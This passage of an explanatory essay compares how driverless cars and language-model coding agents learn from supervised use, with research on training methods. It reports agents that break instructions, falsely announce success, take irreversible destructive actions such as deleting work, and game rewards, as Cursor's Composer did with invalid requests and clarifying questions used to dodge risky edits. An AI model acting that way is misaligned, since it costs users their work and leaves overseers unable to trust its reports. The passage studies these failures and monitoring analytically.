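There is less evidence on more serious crashes. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tesla's report, also lists zero airbag deployments. Tesla expected four from human drivers, so the upper limit is three quarters of the human rate. Waymo estimates that a typical driver in Atlanta would have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 0.7 in 3.1 million miles, and none about half the time. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so it would take about 300 million miles without a death to show that a robotaxi has a lower death rate.

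The record also can't show whether Tesla's cars are safer or more dangerous than Waymo's. Live in the Future gives Waymo's rate as 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 28% chance of having no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, and Tesla's true rate could be more than twice Waymo's.

With one injury, Tesla would have needed 1.71 million miles instead of 1.08 million, because the upper limit is about 4.74/n with a single event, compared with 3/n with none. One injury therefore wouldn't quite "reset the clock", as Live in the Future puts it.

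The rule assumes that the rate stays the same throughout. About two thirds of the 3.1 million miles came after early September, so most were driven on fairly recent software. The human drivers in the comparison may not have faced the same conditions. In October, Tesla's service in Austin ran from six in the morning until midnight. If the police data include the small hours, when more people drive tired or drunk, Tesla's comparison is too favourable to its cars.

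Most importantly, n has to be distance driven without a supervisor. Customers' ten billion miles can't go into the formula, because a driver supervised every mile and might have prevented an injury. The 3.1 million miles are far better evidence of a driverless car's injury rate than the ten billion.

On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed ten million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with a monitor. If the total excluded those miles, the fleet must have averaged over a million miles a week since 18 October, about twice its best week before that date. That is possible for a fleet growing this fast, but the figure shouldn't go into the formula until Tesla explains what it includes.

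### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless record is much longer. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with only riders on board up to June 2026. Musk declared victory because Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin in one week, more than Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 there in the spring. Nationwide, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week that spring, while Tesla's best week by mid-October was 558,000.

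Waymo has now driven enough for its crash rate to be compared directly with that of human drivers. Over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo (2026) found 82% fewer crashes with any injury than among human drivers in the same areas, and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. These are the company's own figures, but Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that an independent study by IIHS also found lower crash rates. IIHS couldn't compare Waymo with other companies, because in July Waymo was the only large operator that published its driverless mileage.

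An earlier version of Waymo's safety data breaks down the crashes by type. Waymo lists these among the crashes in which somebody was injured:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 262 | 10 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 102 | 57 |
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 |
| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 |

In Waymo's 2020 replays of disengagements, collisions with crossing and turning traffic were the most common kind that operators had prevented. Now that nobody sits behind the wheel, Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest at intersections. The company evidently dealt with the danger before it removed the operators or soon after. The replays identified the problem while operators were still there to brake, but the crash data can't show whether the replays helped solve it.

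Waymo learned from supervised driving too. After the test with commuters, Google decided against having ordinary customers supervise its cars, but it kept trained test drivers in them to watch the road. In the last quarter of 2015, these drivers had to take control seven times less often than a year earlier, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car’s Computer Got Smarter In 2015*.

Waymo did little supervised driving by Tesla's standards. Kothari reports that it took ten years to drive its first ten million autonomous miles on public roads, and one more year to drive the next ten million. By 2020, after roughly 20 million miles, or about 1/500 of Musk's threshold, it was already running some cars around Phoenix without an operator.

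Still, a car with a low injury rate may be unable to handle some situations. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, so these incidents don't change its injury rate. They are still worrying because every car runs the same software. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next probably won't, but a whole fleet can make the same mistake on the same day. Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so its published advantage isn't evidence about freeways.

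Tesla's customers presumably encounter closed lanes and police cars on freeways every day, but a sensible driver takes over in these situations before finding out what the system would do.

### Everything else that differs

The two companies differ in so many ways that their results can't show how much the data contributed.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Trained test drivers | Customers, and later monitors in the robotaxis |
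| Autonomous miles before or around the first driverless service | About 20 million | Over 7 billion |
| Main sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | About 3.1 million by 18 October 2026 |

The companies argue most about their different sensors. On 20 January 2026, Electrek (2026) reported that Krafcik blamed Tesla's failure to remove the monitors on its hardware. He argued that a car with only cameras struggles in blinding sunlight, heavy rain and other difficult conditions. Two days later Tesla removed the first monitors, so cameras were evidently enough for a few cars in Austin. On the earnings call in July, Elluswamy used the 380,000 miles to defend driving without lidar or highly detailed maps, though that was still too few miles to support much of a conclusion.

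If Krafcik is right about difficult conditions, those conditions limit what a system can learn from customers' data. When low sun blinds a camera but the driver lowers the visor, sees a cyclist and brakes, the log contains the braking but not its cause, as with the siren.

Service areas probably explain a good part of the gap between Tesla's two fleets. In October, the robotaxis ran in seven cities that Tesla had chosen in Texas, Florida and California, and Tesla could decide when they drove. Customers take their cars wherever they like. A driving policy may be good enough for Austin in the afternoon but not for an unfamiliar mountain road in snow.

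Electrek points out that Waymo accepts legal responsibility for its cars' driving, while Tesla customers remain responsible for theirs when they use FSD. Tesla might therefore keep requiring a driver to watch the road even where its software has become safe enough to drive without one.

Simulation may have provided much of the testing that Waymo's 20 million miles on the road could not. Urmson said in 2015 that Google was already testing its software across three million simulated miles a day.

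Remote help makes it harder to know whether either company's cars act alone. Electrek reports substantial evidence that Tesla relies heavily on remote monitoring, and that before the launch Tesla had planned "plenty of teleoperation". Waymo also has remote staff who can advise a car when it is unsure what to do. Someone watching through a video link can help a car stuck behind a van, but can probably do little when another driver pulls out a second before impact. If remote staff can stop the car in time, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the car and its remote staff together. Neither company's injury figures show how often remote staff do so.

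The source of Tesla's data is also changing. Under Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, its robotaxis may send back "Fleet Learning" camera recordings. If Tesla trains on these, the improvement in its robotaxis since January comes partly from cars that had no driver to take over, not just from customers' cars.

Krafcik's 2021 remark has held up better than Urmson's comparison with jumping and flying. Tesla reached a driverless service by way of driver assistance, which a strict reading of Urmson would rule out, but it did more than "simply" develop the assistance system further. It chose a city, put monitors in the cars for seven months, tested cars with nobody in them and then removed the monitors, from only a few cars at first. Waymo had done much the same with its test drivers. Nobody has yet gone straight from customers' logs to a driverless car. Tesla's results don't show whether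 those logs saved years of work or whether a few million well-chosen miles would have been enough.

Tesla could have learned more when it removed the monitors in January 2026. The change let it collect data on driving without a human supervisor, which Level 2 logs never contain. If Tesla had chosen at random which cars, routes and hours went without monitors, the difference in crash rates between the two groups would have provided an estimate of how many crashes the monitors were preventing. Starting with the easiest routes would have been safer for passengers but would have left that number unknown.

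## What do copilot records teach a language model, and what do they leave out?

Coding tools have moved from assisting to acting faster than cars have. Tools that once suggested the next edit now take a request, read the project's files, change them and run the program while the programmer watches or does something else. These tools work as agents, but a person still directs them and checks the result, so their logs are supervised-use data.

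### What the programmer adds

In an invented example, an online shop imports its orders every night, and the import has become too slow. A programmer asks a coding agent to speed it up. She has it find the slowest part, then tells it to change only that part. The agent proposes deleting code that reads an outdated file format, but she tells it not to, because one large customer still uses the format. When the agent asks to run a command that will empty the test database, she approves it. In another window, she tries the new import on last night's orders and finds three missing. She tells the agent, which fixes the fault. The import now takes 40 minutes instead of three hours, so she saves the change and ends the session.

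| What she supplied | What the log records | What it only implies or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Her request | The import has to finish before the warehouse opens |
| Its division into parts | Her prompts, in order | A colleague is already rewriting the other parts |
| Unwritten context | Her remark about the customer | Other facts that never came up |
| Permission for a risky step | Her approval | Whether she read the command |
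| Checking | Her message about the missing orders | The test itself, and any checks that found nothing wrong |
| The decision to stop | The saved change and the end of the session | Why 40 minutes was good enough |

The log includes the customer's file format only because the agent was about to make a mistake. If the agent had happened to leave the old code alone, she would not have needed to mention the customer, and a model trained on the log would have had no record of one cause of her decisions.

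Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how people and agents divide the work, using a model's classification of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical session had about four prompts, each of which set off around ten actions by the agent. The log of such a session therefore mostly records execution, and a model that trains only on the agent's side of it gets much more practice at following plans than at making them.

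The user's expertise also seems to affect the result. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users succeeded with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, but it rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. If the difference is real, some of the skill in logs of successful sessions is the user's, and an agent working alone would not have it.

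### Code that survives

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from programmers who installed a logging tool and published its records along with their open-source code. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 prompts. The tool also tracks who wrote each line of code that the programmers committed (saved to the project's history).

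Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. Programmers deleted about 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest. Survival is an obvious candidate for a reward, because it needs no extra work from the user. But it was highest in "vibe coding", where the agent writes practically all of the committed code:

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's code that survived | Security flaws added per 1,000 lines |
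|---|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 25.0% | – | 0.12 |
| Both | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent (at least 99%) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher survival rate could mean either that the agents wrote better code or that users checked it less closely. A small lapse in attention would be enough to explain the higher rate. Suppose 56 of every 100 lines an agent writes are good. A programmer who catches every bad line keeps 56, while one who misses nine keeps 65. A company that rewards survival would give the agent a higher score in the second case, even though its work was identical.

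The security figures fit this explanation. Baumann and colleagues used a program to scan the code before and after each commit for known types of security flaw. Vibe-coded commits added flaws at 3.2 times the rate of joint commits and 3.8 times the rate of commits written by humans alone. People may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project, so the comparison doesn't prove that inattention was the cause.

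In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on the agent in 45.7% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the agent's response) and interrupted it in 4.5%. Pushback was about as common in vibe coding as in other sessions. But a user can complain that a button doesn't work without reading any code, whereas a security flaw usually shows no sign until somebody exploits it. So a model that learns from complaints will get much better evidence about visible bugs than about security flaws.

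The dataset also misses some of the worst sessions. If a programmer throws away everything the agent did, there may be no commit, and without a commit the session isn't included. A language model gave the included sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and given a score of zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

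### What programmers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied programmers' complaints about coding agents. They combined an earlier version of SWE-chat with a second collection, giving 20,574 sessions. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or objected to something it did.

In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, such as a request to keep a database change small. In 26.95% it misread what the programmer wanted, and in 22.58% it misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. Only 17.82% involved faulty code. The remaining categories were misdiagnosing the problem, doing more than the programmer asked for, and running malformed commands. One episode can fall into several categories.

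False reports of success are especially harmful when an agent works alone, because it has to decide for itself when the work is finished. In the invented session, an agent working alone would have stopped with three orders missing.

Most episodes did no harm beyond wasted effort and lost trust. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, for instance when an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted unsaved work. Tang and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the agents are safe on their own, since the programmers were there to catch the mistakes. Of the 1,504 episodes with a resolution visible in the log, 91.49% needed an explicit correction from the programmer, and the agent noticed and fixed the problem by itself in only 2.99%.

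That last figure probably understates what agents can do. The study includes an episode only if the programmer objected, so it largely leaves out mistakes that the agent fixed before anyone noticed. Agents accounted for about 20% of the resolutions for malformed commands, which often produce an error message immediately. The study also omits mistakes that programmers fixed by hand without comment. A model trained on the conversations would miss those corrections too, and might learn to treat the programmer's silence as approval.

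Oversight seems to matter more when people delegate more. Tang and colleagues compared agents in code editors, where programmers tend to work closely with them, with agents run from the command line, which tend to get larger tasks. The command-line agents broke explicit instructions in 49.49% of their episodes, compared with 32.26% for the editor agents. When the command-line agents did damage, it reached beyond the code they were working on about 41% of the time, for example to a live website, compared with about 16% for the editor agents. Programmers in the two groups also used different agents for different work, so delegation may not fully explain these differences.

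Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per prompt fell, but violated instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training has rewarded working code more than obedience or honest reporting, which are harder to measure. Programmers' complaints contain evidence about both, so supervised-use data can teach a model to follow instructions and report honestly, which ordinary software tests usually can't.

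### Approval by habit

A user who says yes when an agent asks for permission may not have judged the action carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex, which its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

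Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. Partway through, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

At those rates, an approval says very little about whether a command is safe. Suppose people approve 97% of safe commands. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by

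0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89

It lowers them by about 11%, but by only about 2% late in a long session, when people approve about 95% of dangerous commands. Real users may be more careful than the testers, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic published the study to support a new product setting, but that doesn't make the testers' approvals more informative.

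People look more closely at plans than at commands. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Similarly, in Baumann and colleagues' logs, the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns was to finish its plan and move on to carrying it out, although that step makes up only about 0.1% of all its actions. A company that wants to learn from users' judgment would probably get more from 100 decisions about plans than from 100 approved commands.

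Users also approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's measurements from early 2026, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet the share of turns that users interrupted rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces parts of Anthropic's report, adds that the default settings at the time required approval for every action, so some of the change may be users adjusting the product to their taste.

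This gives a company fewer judgments, but each is likely to be more informative. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. In this mode, an automated classifier checks actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the hired testers' test. Logs from auto mode mostly record the classifier's decisions, so they add little evidence of what a person would have allowed.

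### Training on the user's reaction

Cursor trains its Tab model directly on which suggestions users accept and reject. Jackson and colleagues report that after this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted those it made at a 28% higher rate.

Most of that improvement came from making fewer bad suggestions. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would still accept 30 of them, or about 38%. The number of rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. This makes Tab less annoying, but an agent that is unsure about the fourth step of a task can't skip it and wait for the programmer to write it.

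Cursor trains Composer, the model for its coding agent, in a similar way. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company releases a version to users, collects billions of tokens from their sessions and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it again. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version in training. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

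Those gains are modest, and both measures depend on what users notice. Still, Cursor has a good reason for training on live use. Composer trains mostly in simulated coding environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving instructions. Training with real users avoids the errors that a simulated user introduces. Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users are harder to cheat. In a simulation, a model that finds a loophole gets a higher score, but a person who needed working software is likely to object.

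Composer still found loopholes. It has to write a request in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid requests, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

### Questions that avoid blame

The other loophole was subtler. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because a bad edit could lower its reward but it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward favoured asking no matter how often Composer did it, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the model's behaviour.

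Even a reward without this fault can teach a model to rely on the user. In an invented example, an edit that the user keeps earns 1, an edit that the user rejects costs 1, and a question earns 0. The model has a 60% chance of getting an edit right, and the user's answer to a question would raise that to 90%. The average rewards are then:

- editing at once: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2
- asking, then editing with the answer: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8
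- asking when nobody answers: 0

The model does best to ask when a user is present, but when it is alone, it does better to edit at once or look for the answer elsewhere, such as in the project's old messages. If it trains only with users who answer, its questions always get replies, so training gives it no incentive to learn either alternative. This reward also ignores the user's time, so the model has no incentive to search before asking a user who is present.

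A model may also fail to learn to test its own work. If users normally run the program and report what is broken, handing over untested work has few consequences for the model. Training on users' reactions discourages this only to the extent that users test the work and complain.

Other agents ask too little. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and they suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. A good agent needs to know when a question is worth the interruption, which depends partly on whether anyone is available to answer.

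### Agents that work until the pull request

Some records already come from agents that people supervise much less closely. For *AgentLogs* (2026), Richards, Horikawa and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions on 363,624 tasks from GitHub's cloud agent platform, nearly all of them run by GitHub's Copilot agent. A programmer assigns the agent a task, and it works by itself on GitHub's servers until it opens or updates a pull request, which people can then review. The logs of public projects are visible to everyone, so programmers didn't have to opt in, and the collection includes sessions that failed or whose code nobody used.

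The cloud agent made an average of 46 tool calls per session, such as opening a file or running a test, compared with about nine per user prompt in SWE-chat. The comparison is rough because the tools differ, but the cloud agent evidently works much longer without human input. Its logs should therefore contain more examples of the agent continuing after its own uncorrected mistakes, which closely supervised records lack.

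People still supervise the agent, but mostly between sessions. About 42% of the sessions began when someone called on it in a pull request comment or a review. Richards and colleagues note that the session records often don't store the comments or the project's instruction files, which may appear elsewhere in the log but are hard to extract reliably. So a researcher may know that a session failed without knowing exactly what the person had asked for.

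Most Cursor users now react within an hour of an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours and give rarer but clearer feedback, because they would be judging a finished result instead of a single edit.

A judgment of the finished result is also more relevant to an agent working alone, because nobody has repaired the work along the way. But if a user rejects the result of 46 tool calls, the rejection doesn't show which call went wrong, whereas an objection to one edit identifies the mistake. Cursor already finds that it needs large batches of training data because users' reactions are so noisy, and longer tasks will give it fewer reactions to average.

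### Recording people at their own work

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to record them doing the work themselves. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

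Meta wanted to use recordings of people working without an AI agent to teach its models ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from a menu and using keyboard shortcuts. Because the person did all the work, there is no need to separate their skill from an agent's. But to copy a click, a model needs a record of what was on the screen at the time, and occasional snapshots may not provide one. The person may also have clicked because of a phone call or meeting that the software didn't record.

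In an interview described in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth said that variety mattered far more than a high volume of similar examples. He gave this as the reason Meta widened the option to pause the recording, an option it had at first refused to offer.

Employees had objected from the start. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. Some feared that the recordings would capture passwords and immigration documents, or help build systems that would replace them. In June, Meta let employees pause the software for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. The pauses protected employees, but they also mean the recordings contain fewer examples of the tasks in which an agent would need to be most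 careful.

Later that month, an engineer warned that anyone inside the company could open databases of the recordings, and Meta suspended the programme, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. It was still suspended in September. Meta has said taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

Reports conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings. Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) says the programme tracked employees for AI training, which may describe only its purpose. Business Standard reports that Meta hasn't explained whether it used the data to train anything, and Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found the accounts contradictory and took no side. Bosworth said a researcher working with the data had put a transformed version in the wrong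 place. Meta had therefore begun to process the recordings, but that doesn't establish that it trained a model on them.

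## What training lets a language model agent work without a supervisor?

As of late 2026, language model agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents complete research tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

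The agents' success depends heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at about three quarters of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model.

People also still help the agents. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, according to Fortune (2026). If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, so agents would have completed over 70% with occasional help. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that September's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the real rates may differ.

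### What developers have said about training

These figures don't show which training produced the improvement. Between March and October, OpenAI could have changed its models, the tools around them and the kinds of tasks its researchers handed over.

Cursor trains its agent mostly in simulated coding environments, but also uses live users' reactions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, describes the most common method as training on fully specified tasks with an automatic check and no human in the loop. A year earlier, *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that most language model agents still learned by copying expert demonstrations.

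None of this shows how much each kind of training contributed to the strongest agents. Practice with automatic checks probably contributed a lot, partly because a company with the best model has no better model to copy. This is an inference, since the direct comparisons come from much smaller models, which researchers can train several times in different ways.

### Practice with automatic checks

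In reinforcement learning for coding agents, the environment is usually a copy of a software project with a known fault. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it decides it has finished. A program then runs the project's tests and turns the results into a reward. Li, Jin and colleagues set the reward to the fraction of originally failing tests that pass after the agent's changes, or to zero if the changes broke a test that had passed before.

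A common method has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. In its simplest form, the training signal for each attempt is

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 each and the rest get 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives each successful attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one −0.25. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

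Training an agent on its own unsupervised attempts, scored by tests, provides much of what records of supervised use lack. Nobody fixes the agent's mistakes along the way, so it has to work from its own earlier output, mistakes included. Training rewards it more for noticing and undoing a bad edit than for leaving the edit in place. Every attempt also runs to an end that the tests can score, whereas a supervisor who takes over cuts the system's attempt short. And since no user asks "are you sure?", the agent can't learn to wait for that question before it checks its work.

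The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If all eight attempts fail, they all have an advantage of zero and the agent learns nothing from them. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.4% when p = 0.5 and 85% when p = 0.02. Developers therefore often begin by having the model copy an expert.

### An expert who takes over at random

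Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, changed which situations the model copies the expert in. Their method, published in December 2025, uses a weaker model, the student, and a stronger one, the expert:

1. The student starts to repair a fault in a software project.
2. At a random turn among the first 30, the expert takes over and works to the end. It receives the whole history in its own format, and nobody tells it that another model wrote the first part.
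3. The project's tests check the repair. The researchers discard every run that fails, along with successful runs in which a model got stuck repeating itself.
4. The student trains to copy the expert's part only. Its own part remains as the context in which the expert acted.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for the fault without finding it. The expert then took over, found it, and wrote and tested a repair. The student can learn from this run how to continue after a long, failed search, which an expert working alone would rarely need to do.

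These runs resemble a driver's takeovers but are more informative in two ways. The expert takes over at random, so the data aren't limited to moments that alarmed somebody. The tests also show whether the expert's correction worked. Like a driver's takeover, the run doesn't show how the student would have finished, but the researchers can rerun the student on the same task and let it continue without the expert.

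Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using student models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The smaller model solved 14% more problems when trained with the method than when trained to copy complete expert runs, and the larger model solved 13% more. For the larger model, the comparison was between training on 2,000 complete expert runs and training on a mixture of 961 corrections and 961 complete runs. The model trained on the mixture solved 23 more problems, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. Chance could account for some of that difference.

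The results for the larger student show what mattered:

| Training of the 32B student | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond its starting point | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, with the student's part copied too | 31.8% |
| Corrections, with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |

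The student had already learned from 2,000 complete expert runs before the experiment, so another 3,000 helped less than a smaller set that included corrections. In early experiments, though, a mixture of corrections and complete runs did better than either alone. Later takeovers also seemed to help slightly more. Students whose expert took over in turns 16 to 30 solved 32.6% of the problems, compared with 31% when it took over in the first few turns, a difference of only eight problems.

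### When copying your own successes hurts

Training the 32B student on its own part of each run removed nearly all the benefit, even though all of those runs had succeeded. Training it on successful runs it had completed alone made it much worse than before. Neither change had much effect on the 7B student.

A likely reason is that the tests only check the final result. Suppose an agent opens the same file 20 times, then finds the fault and repairs it. The run passes, and a student model that copies it learns both to repair the fault and to keep reopening files. Lauffer and colleagues found such loops even among runs that passed, and removed 8.46% of the runs in the 7B experiment. When they left those runs in, the 7B student solved 11% of the problems in a related set, SWE-bench Lite, instead of 17%.

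A carmaker makes a similar mistake when it treats every stretch where the driver didn't take over as good driving. Reinforcement learning can reduce the problem by comparing successes with failures. If the agent rereads files as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, the rereading gets about as much blame as credit. This doesn't always work, and Lauffer and colleagues expect loops to be a problem for reinforcement learning too, because some tasks are easy enough that an agent can get stuck in loops and still solve them.

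### How far the student drifts

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how the student's situations move away from the expert's. They had two students and the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt ten tasks 50 times each. At every turn, another model turned the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers that represent its content. The researchers then compared the student's lists with the expert's using the Fréchet distance. For a single number, this distance is

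distance = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, which measure spread. It is zero when both match.

The distance fell slightly over the first ten turns, rose steeply until about turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Two samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout, so longer histories alone didn't cause the growth. Both students had already trained by copying this expert, but that evidently hadn't stopped the drift.

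This is good evidence of growing distribution shift, though from only ten tasks. A different history isn't necessarily worse, because a fault may have several good repairs. The measure also doesn't distinguish a harmless difference in wording from a search in the wrong file.

### A teacher at every turn

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) let the two models alternate within a run. At each turn, the stronger model, the teacher, acts with probability β, and otherwise the student acts. The teacher also supplies the action it would take at every turn, and the student trains to copy it. β falls from round to round. With β = 0.2, the student would take about 40 turns of a 50-turn run, and the teacher would still supply actions to copy for all 50.

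This is close to the original DAgger, but it is easier with a language model than with a human driver, because the model can output the action it would take next without being in control.

The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters and the teacher 30 billion. They trained on 2,338 tasks, and Li, Qiang and colleagues tested them on 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
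|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts, teacher scores each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with the two alternating | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Plain copying accounts for most of the improvement. The students partly learned from it to submit an answer at all. The untrained 4B student submitted a repair for only 52.1% of the problems, compared with 97.6% after copying. DAgger added 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger.

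The extra gain seems to come from the situations in the training data. Li, Qiang and colleagues measured how far the student's predictions were from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With plain copying, this gap shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then grew to 0.126 as training went on, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. On a sample of 100 test problems, the student that only copied peaked at 20% and slipped to 19% with more data, while the DAgger student reached 26%.

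Reinforcement learning barely helped here, but this isn't a fair test of what it can do for a strong agent. Before training, the 8B student solved only 2% of held-out tasks from the collection it trained on, so most groups of attempts would have contained no success. To avoid this, the researchers used 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, an eighth as many as the other methods had. In experiments by Li, Jin and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised another 4B model's score on a different test from 6.0% to 17.0%.

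Both correction methods need an expert that is better than the student. They can bring a small model closer to a large one, but they can't explain how the largest models became good. Lauffer and colleagues suggest other sources of corrections, such as human experts or a model given hints or more time to think. Programmers who take over from a coding agent already provide human corrections, but these are useful for this kind of training only if the log includes the programmers' steps as well as the finished code.

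### Trying the action the expert didn't take

Websites seldom provide a reliable reward. For instance, a form may appear to go through without showing whether the agent filled in each field correctly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a way for an agent to learn from its own actions without a reward.

They begin with recorded expert demonstrations. At each step, the agent proposes several actions that differ from the expert's. The researchers carry these out in the environment and record what happens next, such as an error message after the agent enters an invalid date. The agent can learn from the results in two ways:

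- **Predicting the result.** The agent first trains to predict what each action leads to, then trains to copy the expert.
- **Explaining the difference.** The agent compares the result of its own action with the result of the expert's, writes an explanation of why the expert's was better, and trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

In one example, the task is to buy a shirt for at most $20. The expert clicks on a blue one that costs $15, and the agent proposes a red one for $30. The explanation can be that the red shirt is over budget, a lesson that also applies to other purchases.

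The researchers tested three small models in eight environments, including online shopping, travel planning and simulated household tasks. Both methods beat plain copying in every case. These are some of the success rates for the model with 8 billion parameters:

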